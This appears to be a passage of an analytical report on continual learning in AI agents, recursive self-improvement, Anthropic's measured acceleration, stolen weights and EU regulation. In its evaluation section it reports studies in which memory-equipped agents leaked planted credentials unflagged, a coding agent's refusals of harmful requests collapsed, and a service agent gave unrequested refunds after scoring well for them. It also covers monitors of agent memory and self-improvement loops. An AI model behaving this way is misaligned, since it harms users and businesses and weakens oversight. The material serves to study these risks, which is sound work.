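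Short experiments are bad at telling these cases apart. With a ratio of 0.9 the second round adds 9 points, and with 1.1 it adds 11, a difference that the noise in most of the agent experiments would hide. (There is also a borderline case in which the ratio creeps up towards 1. If round $n$ adds $10/n$ points, there is no ceiling, but the total after 1,000 rounds is only 75.)

The ratio of each round's gain to the previous round's combines two effects. An unchanged learner usually gains less each time because it picks up the easy lessons first, and learning to learn counteracts this decline. If an unchanged learner would gain 60% as much in the next round, the system must become 1/0.6 = 1.67 times as good at learning each round just to keep its gains level. After ten rounds, it would need to be about 165 times as good at learning as at the start. A single improvement to how an agent takes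 notes, however useful, therefore raises a few gains, after which the ratio returns to its earlier value.

### What could move the ratio

| | What could raise the ratio | What could lower it |
|---|---|---|
| The base model's representations | Weight updates that let the model form new concepts | Notes and tools that help only with what the model can already understand |
| Memory capacity | Consolidation into weights, or added capacity | A full context window, or a store so large that searches return the wrong notes |
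| Interference | Sparse updates, replay | Updates that damage earlier gains |
| Checkable feedback | Harder tasks that a program can still score | Work that nobody can score cheaply, or a score that the system learns to exploit |
| Computation | Experience shared between copies, or earnings that pay for more chips | Rounds that cost more and more |

Interference can limit total improvement even if each round of learning adds as much as the last. Suppose each round adds 10 points but erases 5% of earlier gains. The total levels off at 200 points, where the 5% loss equals the 10-point gain. Halving the loss to 2.5% doubles the ceiling to 400. The ceiling disappears only if the method forgets nothing or forgets a share that shrinks toward zero.

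Rising costs can have a similar effect. If every round adds 10 points but costs twice as much as the last, ten rounds cost 1,023 times as much as the first. Improvement could continue indefinitely in principle, but any fixed budget would soon run out. A system that earns money with its new abilities could pay for later rounds, though the gains would then depend on buying more chips as well as on learning.

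The need for feedback is the hardest of these limits to remove with better engineering. The loops that rewrote scaffolds all relied on people to supply an evaluator. As a system improves, it needs harder problems whose solutions can still be checked, and these are much easier to find in mathematics and programming than in work such as managing a team. Tests the system wrote for itself would probably reflect its misunderstandings, as with SEAL.

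### The case for an overhang

People who expect deployed models to soon be able to learn by updating their weights often speak of an overhang, meaning unused potential that one missing piece would release. Language models already hold more facts in their weights than any person could learn, and they learn quickly from context, but they lack a way to move what they learn from context into their weights. *Titans*, Nested Learning and end-to-end test-time training are early versions of such a method. If one of them worked at full scale, a system could combine these two abilities, and the gain might come quickly.

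After developers began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length in late 2024, the length of the tasks that AI agents could complete started doubling faster, and many researchers credit the new training. Learning during long tasks could have a similar effect, because an agent would no longer have to compress weeks of work into repeated summaries. The agent could also generate the experience it learns from next.

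Supporters also think that forgetting can be solved. Rich Sutton, a co-author of the *Nature* study on loss of plasticity, founded the company Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind his team's method for keeping networks able to learn. He and Javed think an agent must keep correcting its picture of the world because the world is so much more complex than the agent.

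Even if all of this is right, it supports a large gain more than an unlimited one. An overhang is by definition a fixed amount of unused potential, so releasing it could produce a jump and then a plateau. An agent in a complex world has a reason to keep learning forever, but if its network is finite, it may have to give up some old knowledge to take in new knowledge, and could keep adapting without its overall ability rising. Open-ended improvement would also require the better learner to find better ways to learn, which the small experiments with these architectures haven't tested.

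### The case for waiting for the next model

The opposing view distinguishes information from ability. An agent at a company needs to know how the company works, and it can write this down in short notes and longer documents. On this view, notes can make up for nearly everything a model fails to learn about one job, but reasoning about unfamiliar problems improves only when the developer trains a new model.

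Suppose an agent has a million-token context window and keeps half of it free for work. If it does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of permanent notes after each one, the notes fill the other half in 50 days. By then its developer may have released a new model. The new model is given the notes, condenses them and has room for more. The company's knowledge accumulates across models, and ability rises with each release.

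Some evidence supports this division. Stronger models sometimes gained almost nothing from skills or scaffolds that helped weaker ones, and on Polyglot, changing the model improved results more than 80 iterations of scaffold search did. People are a rough parallel, since adults keep gaining knowledge for decades after their ability to solve unfamiliar problems stops rising in early adulthood. But the division isn't complete. Weight updates made during use helped Fallah and colleagues' defender resist attacks it had never encountered, which looks more like a skill than a stored fact.

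The two views also differ less as releases become more frequent. If the developer in the example trained on the agents' experience every 50 days, most people would call each result a new model, but training every five hours, as Cursor does, would be hard to distinguish from continual learning. The practical difference between the views is whether a small update made from deployment experience can add general ability, or whether that takes the scale and variety of a full training run.

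### Retraining as a delay

Retraining might also prevent runaway progress because it takes months. Tom Davidson, who led the 2023 review of post-training enhancements, examined this possibility in what he calls a rough research note, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A software intelligence explosion is a period of accelerating progress driven by better software alone, after AI systems have taken over all research on AI software.

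Davidson measures the acceleration by the number of times software must double in efficiency before the pace of progress doubles. He estimates about five, though it could be as low as two or higher than ten. He then accounts for retraining, with the developer alternating between improving the software and training a new model. To double the pace of the whole cycle, both steps must take half as long. Five doublings of efficiency make the research twice as fast, and a sixth lets the developer train an equally capable model with half the compute, and so in half the time. Needing six doublings instead of five makes acceleration take about 20% longer. In an extreme case where one doubling would have been enough, retraining raises the number to two, a much larger change.

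He also built a spreadsheet model of what happens after full automation, starting with an AI that took 100 days to train. In the version with retraining, half the compute goes to research and half to continually retraining the AI. In the version without, all of it goes to research and each improvement takes effect at once. The table gives the months until the equations reach infinity. Real progress would hit some other limit first.

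| Software doublings needed to double the pace | 4.3 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1.3 |
| Retraining, first run took 100 days | 27 | 16 | 10 | 4.6 |
| Retraining, first run took 30 days | 16 | 10 | – | 3.2 |

The equations reach infinity in a finite time because the time for each doubling shrinks by a constant ratio. If three doublings double the pace, each one takes about 79% as long as the one before. With 1.2 months for the first, the total is 1.2/(1 − 0.79), or just under six months. This is the same sum that gave 25 points earlier, with months in place of points. (The spreadsheet's answer is five months because the pace also rises within each doubling.)

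Retraining triples the time in the spreadsheet but adds only 20% in Davidson's simpler analysis, because the spreadsheet starts with a long training run even though software is already improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. If developers automate research gradually, they will probably have shortened their training runs by then, and the delay will be closer to 20%. Both calculations assume that a developer can finish a training run faster by spreading it over more chips. Davidson accepts that retraining could slow progress much more if developers can't do this.

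So if progress would accelerate without the need for retraining, retraining seems only to delay the acceleration. Learning during use could remove part of that delay. Davidson's version without retraining covers improvements that don't need a new model, such as better prompts, better use of tools, cheaper inference and perhaps fine-tuning. But it assumes that these improvements can keep doubling for as long as better training methods can. The experiments with prompts and scaffolds provide no evidence for this, so the five months are best read as the extreme case in which learning during use can do everything that retraining does.

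Besides training time, Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, consider a second obstacle, the costly experiments often needed to test new algorithms. They conclude that there are possible ways round both.

### The strength of the feedback loop

Whether progress would accelerate at all is a separate question, which economists can address with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one of its inputs rises by 1%. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use elasticities to follow an improvement from better algorithms to more capable AI, then to more research, and back to better algorithms. They measure algorithmic efficiency, $A$, by how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. The compute needed to match GPT-2,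 a 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

Progress keeps accelerating by itself, with no growth in staff or chips, if the product of three terms exceeds 1:

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times \varepsilon_{R,C}\times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Here $g_A$ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and $g_R$ is the growth rate of research effort, which combines staff, experiments and AI assistance. The elasticity $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ measures how strongly research effort responds to AI capability, and $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ measures how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

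They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so the first term is 1. Earlier studies put the last term at about 6.5. To sustain an acceleration, the middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so one more point on the index must make research over 15% more productive. They estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. The feedback loop is therefore currently too weak to sustain an acceleration, though they see ample evidence that it has been strengthening.

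Multiplying the three terms gives 1 × 0.09 × 6.5 = 0.59, which plays the same role as the ratio $r$ and is close to the 0.6 in the first example. If researchers' own work raises algorithmic efficiency by 1%, the loop adds a further 0.59%, then 0.34%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. A loop of this strength more than doubles the effect of the researchers' work but doesn't continue without it.

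The estimate is sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list a study that puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year across all of AI development. With that figure and the same research effort, the first term would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, below the observed 9%. But if research effort were growing fivefold a year, the threshold would rise to about 23%. Faster growth in effort is plausible, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. We would need much better data from the companies to settle whether the product is above or below 1.

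Even a ratio above 1 might not last. Suppose a training process has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If that step came to need no compute, the process would still use half as much as before, so efficiency could at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect temporary growth spurts like this, and they think AI will help most where results are easy to check. By the same reasoning, a deployed agent whose notes, tools and scaffold keep improving while the model stays fixed should gain quickly at first and then be limited by what the model can't do.

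They also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI research, from broad ones, which matter in the wider economy. AI could become extremely good at optimising algorithms without a similar acceleration elsewhere. The loop they describe connects the capabilities of one generation of models with those of the next. Each cycle includes a new training run, so it isn't learning during use in the strict sense.

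### What researchers think might stop it

In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three researchers to suppose that superintelligent systems had not transformed the world by 2036 and to give the most likely technical reason. Each answer is the researcher's best case for slow progress, not necessarily a forecast.

Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, described a future in which AI becomes extremely good at anything people turn into a benchmark or training environment, but a persistent gap remains between these and real work. Continual learning would also have to remain unsolved. He thinks this combination is unlikely because reinforcement learning already generalizes to new tasks to some extent. In his scenario, the supply of checkable feedback would limit progress.

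John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said that each new model impresses people for a month or so before they notice its weaknesses, such as poor judgement or failure to check its own work. A model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make that person 100 times more productive, because the rest of the job still limits how fast they can work. Schulman can imagine this cycle repeating more times than people expect. That would mean steady progress through new models, with no single system that takes off on its own.

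An AI even slightly better than every human researcher might not lead to very rapid progress, according to Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten. Many people expect that it would, because a company could run hundreds of thousands of copies at high speed. O'Neill thinks the outcome depends on how far today's combination of transformers and reinforcement learning is from the best learner that could run on a chip. If the gap is large and the current method is a dead end, the copies might refine it without finding a better one.

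### Acceleration inside Anthropic

Anthropic's own records are the best public evidence of AI speeding up AI development. In November 2026 the company amended its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. In a passage quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, Anthropic warns that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch article, the warning concerns future models. Anthropic has not found that any current model crosses the threshold and is still evaluating the data.

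Companies have legal reasons to list every risk in such a filing, so the warning alone is weak evidence. Stronger evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, whose researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October and published their findings on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this share is very uncertain.

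The acceleration comes from new models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models whose training runs ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October. The trend METR measured connects the scores of separate models, each with its own training run. The documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 gives an estimate of 1.7 times the earlier pace without the newest models, and including them raised it to 1.9. Anthropic's staff use the current model mainly as an assistant in building the next, and the findings include no measurement of one deployed model improving through its own work.

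Anthropic's plans involve the same kind of loop. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz interprets the original October filing as a plan built around "closing the loop", in which AI builds its own successors. He also reports Anthropic's claim that it would lose to its rivals without this.

The pace can double while the ratio is still below 1. In the simple model, a loop with a ratio of 0.5 eventually doubles the growth that outside effort would produce, since 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, and the acceleration then ends. The true ratio would have to be somewhat higher to double the pace, because part of the growth in capability comes from larger training runs that the loop doesn't speed up. The multiplier rises steeply as the ratio nears 1, from 5 at 0.8 to 10 at 0.9, so a modest strengthening of the loop could speed up growth considerably.

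The bottlenecks that Schulman described may explain why Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures than METR. In informal polls, employees said the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. If AI made 55% of the company's work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go only about twice as fast. Even an infinitely fast assistant would raise the total speed-up only to about 2.2 times, because the other 45% of the work would take as long as before.

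METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, computation or data over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, since its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work. Its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. Outsiders also can't examine most of the strongest evidence, because Anthropic removed it before publication to avoid speeding up other developers.

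Readers of the same findings draw different conclusions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He noted METR's finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, and said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stands against its safety policy.

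## What learning during use requires, and what a copy of the weights carries

Anthropic can start a large training run every month or two, which very few organisations can afford. Most ways of learning during use need far less, and some need only a model and a computer to run it on.

### What an operator needs

The last column gives the scale of one experiment with each method.

| Method | Hardware | Experience it learns from | Skilled work | Scale in one experiment |
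|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past attempts in context | Inference only, with memory for a longer cache | Earlier attempts, preferably marked right or wrong | Little | $18 to $30 for a run of Continual Learning Bench |
| External memory | Inference only, plus ordinary storage | The same | Choosing what to store and retrieve | $14 (a notepad) to $63 (ACE) for the same run |
| Rewriting the scaffold | Inference only, for many test runs | A benchmark that a program can score | A safe place to run the agent's code, and a score the agent can't change | $22,000 for 80 iterations |
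| Updates while reading a text | Inference, after some extra training | The text itself | Adapting the model's architecture | 35 billion tokens of extra training for a 4-billion-weight model |
| Training on one problem | Training | One problem with a graded score | Writing the scoring program | $500 for one problem |
| Continual fine-tuning | Training and inference together | A steady stream of scored tasks | Designing rewards, testing each version, undoing bad updates | Two H100 chips for one agent |

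The reading method needs only a modest amount of extra training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) approximate the computation in a training run as 6 × weights × tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10²⁰ operations here. One H100 running at half its peak speed would do this in about 470 hours.

Feedback is often harder to get than hardware. Even the best context-only agent in Mirtaheri and colleagues' study needed feedback on every attempt, because it kept only the successful ones. A company with no automatic way to check its work can buy the chips for continual fine-tuning and still lack the feedback to train on.

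### Separate weights for each user

To generate a token, a chip reads the model's weights from its memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Providers therefore process many users' requests together, so one read serves them all. If 64 users each had their own version of the weights, the chip would have to read 64 versions to generate one token for each user.

A hypothetical model with 60 layers, each with seven tables of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, has 6.7 billion weights, which take up 13.4 GB at two bytes each. A rank-32 adapter for all 420 tables holds 108 million numbers, or 215 MB. Storing a full copy of the model for each of a thousand users would take 13.4 TB, while storing one shared model and an adapter for each user would take about 228 GB. An adapter of this size takes up as much memory as the cache for 875 tokens of conversation in the earlier cache-size example.

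Adapters preserve most of the efficiency of sharing a model, because the chip still reads the large weight tables once for the whole group and does only a small extra calculation for each user. Training can't be shared in the same way, because the steps that train one user's adapter don't improve anyone else's. Training on a token also takes about three times as much computation as reading it.

Training one shared model on all users' experience, as Cursor does, spreads that cost across them, but one customer's information may then appear in another's answers. A provider therefore has to choose between lower cost and privacy.

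### What comes with a copy

Someone may have only a copy of the weights, because the developer released them or a thief took them. No published experiment seems to have compared such a copy with its original over time, so the table is an inference from experiments on the separate methods.

| Source of the original's ability | In the copy? | How the holder could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and post-training | Yes | No need |
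| Lasting updates merged before the copy was made | Yes | No need |
| Adapters stored separately | Only if the holder has those files too | Train new ones |
| Notes, worked cases and skills | No | Collect new ones, or use another model's notes |
| Scaffold | No | Use a public one, or search for a better one |
| Feedback from the developer's users | No | Find other users, or work on tasks that a program can check |

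Someone with a copy of the weights can probably reproduce most of the gains that require only a task whose results can be checked. Learning from context works immediately because it depends on the weights. A small company could also afford a scaffold search like the Darwin Gödel Machine's. Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues reviewed were cheap compared with the original training.

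Local knowledge is harder to replace. A developer's agent may have a year of notes on a customer's database, and a copy of the weights includes none of them. This hardly matters to a holder with different customers, but it matters a great deal to a thief who wants to imitate the developer's service for the same customers. A thief who also stole the notes could use them easily, and they could help even with a different model, since one model's notes also helped another in Tablan and colleagues' bank experiment.

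A broad user base is the hardest thing to copy. Someone with a copy of the weights and a few hundred users can't collect as much feedback as a company like Cursor. Monitoring and filters that run outside the model also stay with the developer, which makes a stolen copy easier to misuse.

### Whether a copy falls behind faster

A copy of a model's weights stays as good as the original until the next release, provided the original doesn't change before then. If the original keeps learning during use, the copy may fall behind sooner, but only where that learning improves the original's general ability and the copy's holder can't make similar gains.

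In the earlier example, the gains level off at 25 points. Someone who copies the weights after three rounds gets 19.6 points and can fall at most 5.4 behind. Someone who copies them before the first round could fall 25 points behind, but could also run similar rounds. If the gains didn't shrink from one round to the next, the gap would keep growing for anyone who had copied the weights but couldn't match those gains. The evidence for such open-ended gains is weak, so new training runs will probably open a larger gap than learning during use.

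People with a copy of an openly released model may also add skills, notes and adapters after a government has tested it, and nobody would have to tell the government.

### Testing a system that keeps changing

In a 2026 ICML talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Stephanie Chan argues that widely deployed agents that learn continually would pose major challenges for evaluation and alignment, because many of the techniques assume a single static model. Repeating the tests later doesn't fix this, because the agent's work may have changed too.

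Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Remembering More, Risking More* when they ran an email agent through 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Unsafe answers accumulated whether or not the agent had memory, as the messages became more sensitive towards the end. The researchers therefore separated the effect of memory from that of the more sensitive messages.

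1. They gave the agent the first part of a stream of harmless office work and saved a copy of its memory.
2. They asked it 40 fixed test questions without letting it store anything from them.
3. They asked the same model the same questions without memory.
4. They counted a violation against the memory only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without it was safe, and the unsafe content came from the memory.
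5. They repeated this after every 200 further interactions.

The violation rate on two invented streams, a medical practice and a university office, rose to between 30% and 50% with memory systems that search widely through the past. It stayed between 10% and 20% with a memory that holds only recent items. The researchers chose the test questions because at least one memory system had failed on them in a pilot, so these rates are much higher than an ordinary user would see. The rates on randomly chosen questions were lower but also rose. Shuffling the stream mostly did not remove the rise, so the amount of stored material seems to matter more than its order.

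In one case, with no attacker involved, an agent had summarised two emails about severance pay, one for £15,000 and one for £25,000, as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000.

The researchers also tested agents with access to a computer's files and passwords on two platforms, OpenClaw and SecLaw. They planted fake credentials and gave the agents 20 ordinary developer tasks, with up to 20,000 tokens of routine notes in memory. Credential leaks increased with the length of the notes in all seven pairings of model and platform. GPT-5.4's leak rate reached 10% on OpenClaw and 30% on SecLaw, or two and six of the 20 tasks. No agent flagged the unsafe behaviour.

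A monitor that checked the retrieved notes before the agent answered caught 97% of the violations in the medical stream and 98% in the university stream. Judging by its reported scores, though, only about half of its alarms were correct in the first and about 40% in the second. An operator could use it to trigger a second check, but blocking every flagged answer would also block many without violations.

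In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B wrote down strategies over three rounds of ordinary bug fixing. With these strategies in its context, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, although its weights had not changed. Some of the drop in refusals may come from having any block of coding advice in the context, regardless of its content.

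An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from positive feedback. Shao and colleagues describe a customer-service agent whose records linked refunds with satisfied customers, so it began offering refunds nobody had asked for. They wrote 40 such cases, and in over 60% of them leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the action that had scored well before, even though it harmed the user or the business.

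Weight updates can cause similar drift. The researchers trained two 7-billion-weight models for 200 steps on coding tasks the models had written themselves. In tests every ten steps, the share of safe answers fell steadily. At least one was a base model, which has had little safety training to lose, so a finished assistant might behave differently. But a computer-use agent that chose its own training tasks also stopped refusing harmful instructions and stopped avoiding phishing sites.

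An operator could regularly test saved copies of each agent's memory, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did. Testing 1,000 customers' agents on 40 questions a week, with and without memory, would produce 80,000 answers, which a program could grade. Rare failures are harder to catch. An agent that passes all 40 questions could still fail about 7% of the time, and the test would almost certainly miss a dangerous behaviour that appears once in 10,000 requests. Developers can spend weeks looking for such behaviour before a release, but they can't do that for every customer's agent or for a model that gets new weights every five hours.

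Another option is to check the memory itself. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes measuring how far the embedding of an agent's memory has moved from the embedding of a trusted record. This could show when repeated summarizing has lost material. But it would be a weak check on single facts, because "prices are in cents" and "prices are in dollars" probably have very similar embeddings.

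### Small updates under the EU's rules

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to document them, among other duties. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines treat updates by a model's original provider differently from updates by others.

For the original provider, everything after the start of the large pre-training run counts as the same model, however often the weights change. The provider must keep the documentation up to date, and a provider of one of the most advanced models must assess its risks continuously. The computation used for small updates adds to the model's total, and the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is among the most advanced. Under the guidelines, providers who expect to stay below this threshold should keep tracking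 computation throughout the model's life.

Another company that modifies the model becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or serious risks. The guidelines treat a modification that uses more than a third of the original training computation as an indication of such a change. They refer to "the modification" in the singular and give no rule for adding up a series of small ones.

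Adding them up would rarely make a difference, however. One example in the guidelines is a model with 1.7 billion weights, trained on 36 trillion tokens. A company that fine-tuned all the weights on a billion tokens a day would take about 33 years to reach a third of that, or 12 trillion tokens. Behaviour can change much sooner. O'Neill and colleagues found that teaching a model 20 invented facts cut its general score by almost 19 points.

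Notes and scaffold changes use no training computation, so they can't reach the threshold. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* says the threshold may miss changes that alter a model's behaviour and risks with little computation. The broader test of significant change could still cover them, but somebody would have to measure the change. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) warns that possibly nobody will update the model's documentation after changes below the threshold.

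The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. If such a system keeps learning, changes that its provider defined and assessed in advance don't require a new assessment. To define those changes, the provider has to predict what learning will do. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) write that they know of no technique that can limit in advance how far fine-tuning will change behaviour, and they doubt that one will appear soon.

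The study suggests comparing the behaviour of the old and new models directly, including their answers to individual questions. If two models both score 80%, one can be right and the other wrong on as many as 40% of the questions, which an average would hide. The study leaves policymakers to decide how much change makes a model new.

Even an approved update can cause problems in other systems. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a hospital where one system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses the rating to set its alarms. If the first system learns from newer patients, its ratings change meaning and the alarms may become less reliable, even though the second system hasn't been changed. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing its guidelines on such modifications.

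### Forgoing continual learning

In February 2026 Amodei told the columnist Ross Douthat that fixed weights have made alignment easier, because every copy of an agent is the same and "the alignment is a constant thing". He said learning on the job would bring new alignment problems. He suggested that one way to make AI safe might be to prevent it from learning continually, perhaps through an international agreement. He was sceptical that such treaties would work but said this kind of limit "at least doesn't seem dead on arrival".

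The sacrifice looks small to Amodei, who thinks pre-training and learning from context may be enough. If Patel is right that models can't do most jobs without continual learning, companies that agreed to the limit would give up a great deal of money and be tempted to break it.

A ban on weight updates would also not cover much of the drift researchers have measured. The coding agent that stopped refusing almost half of the harmful requests had fixed weights and a growing memory. A ban that also covered memory would remove a feature that millions of people already use.

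An agreement would also need to distinguish continual learning from frequent releases. Requiring a full safety test before new weights are deployed might be easier to apply than a ban on learning, and inspectors could check that a provider's weights match the version that passed. This could work for the few companies that run leading models on their own servers, but not for someone who fine-tunes downloaded weights on two H100 chips.
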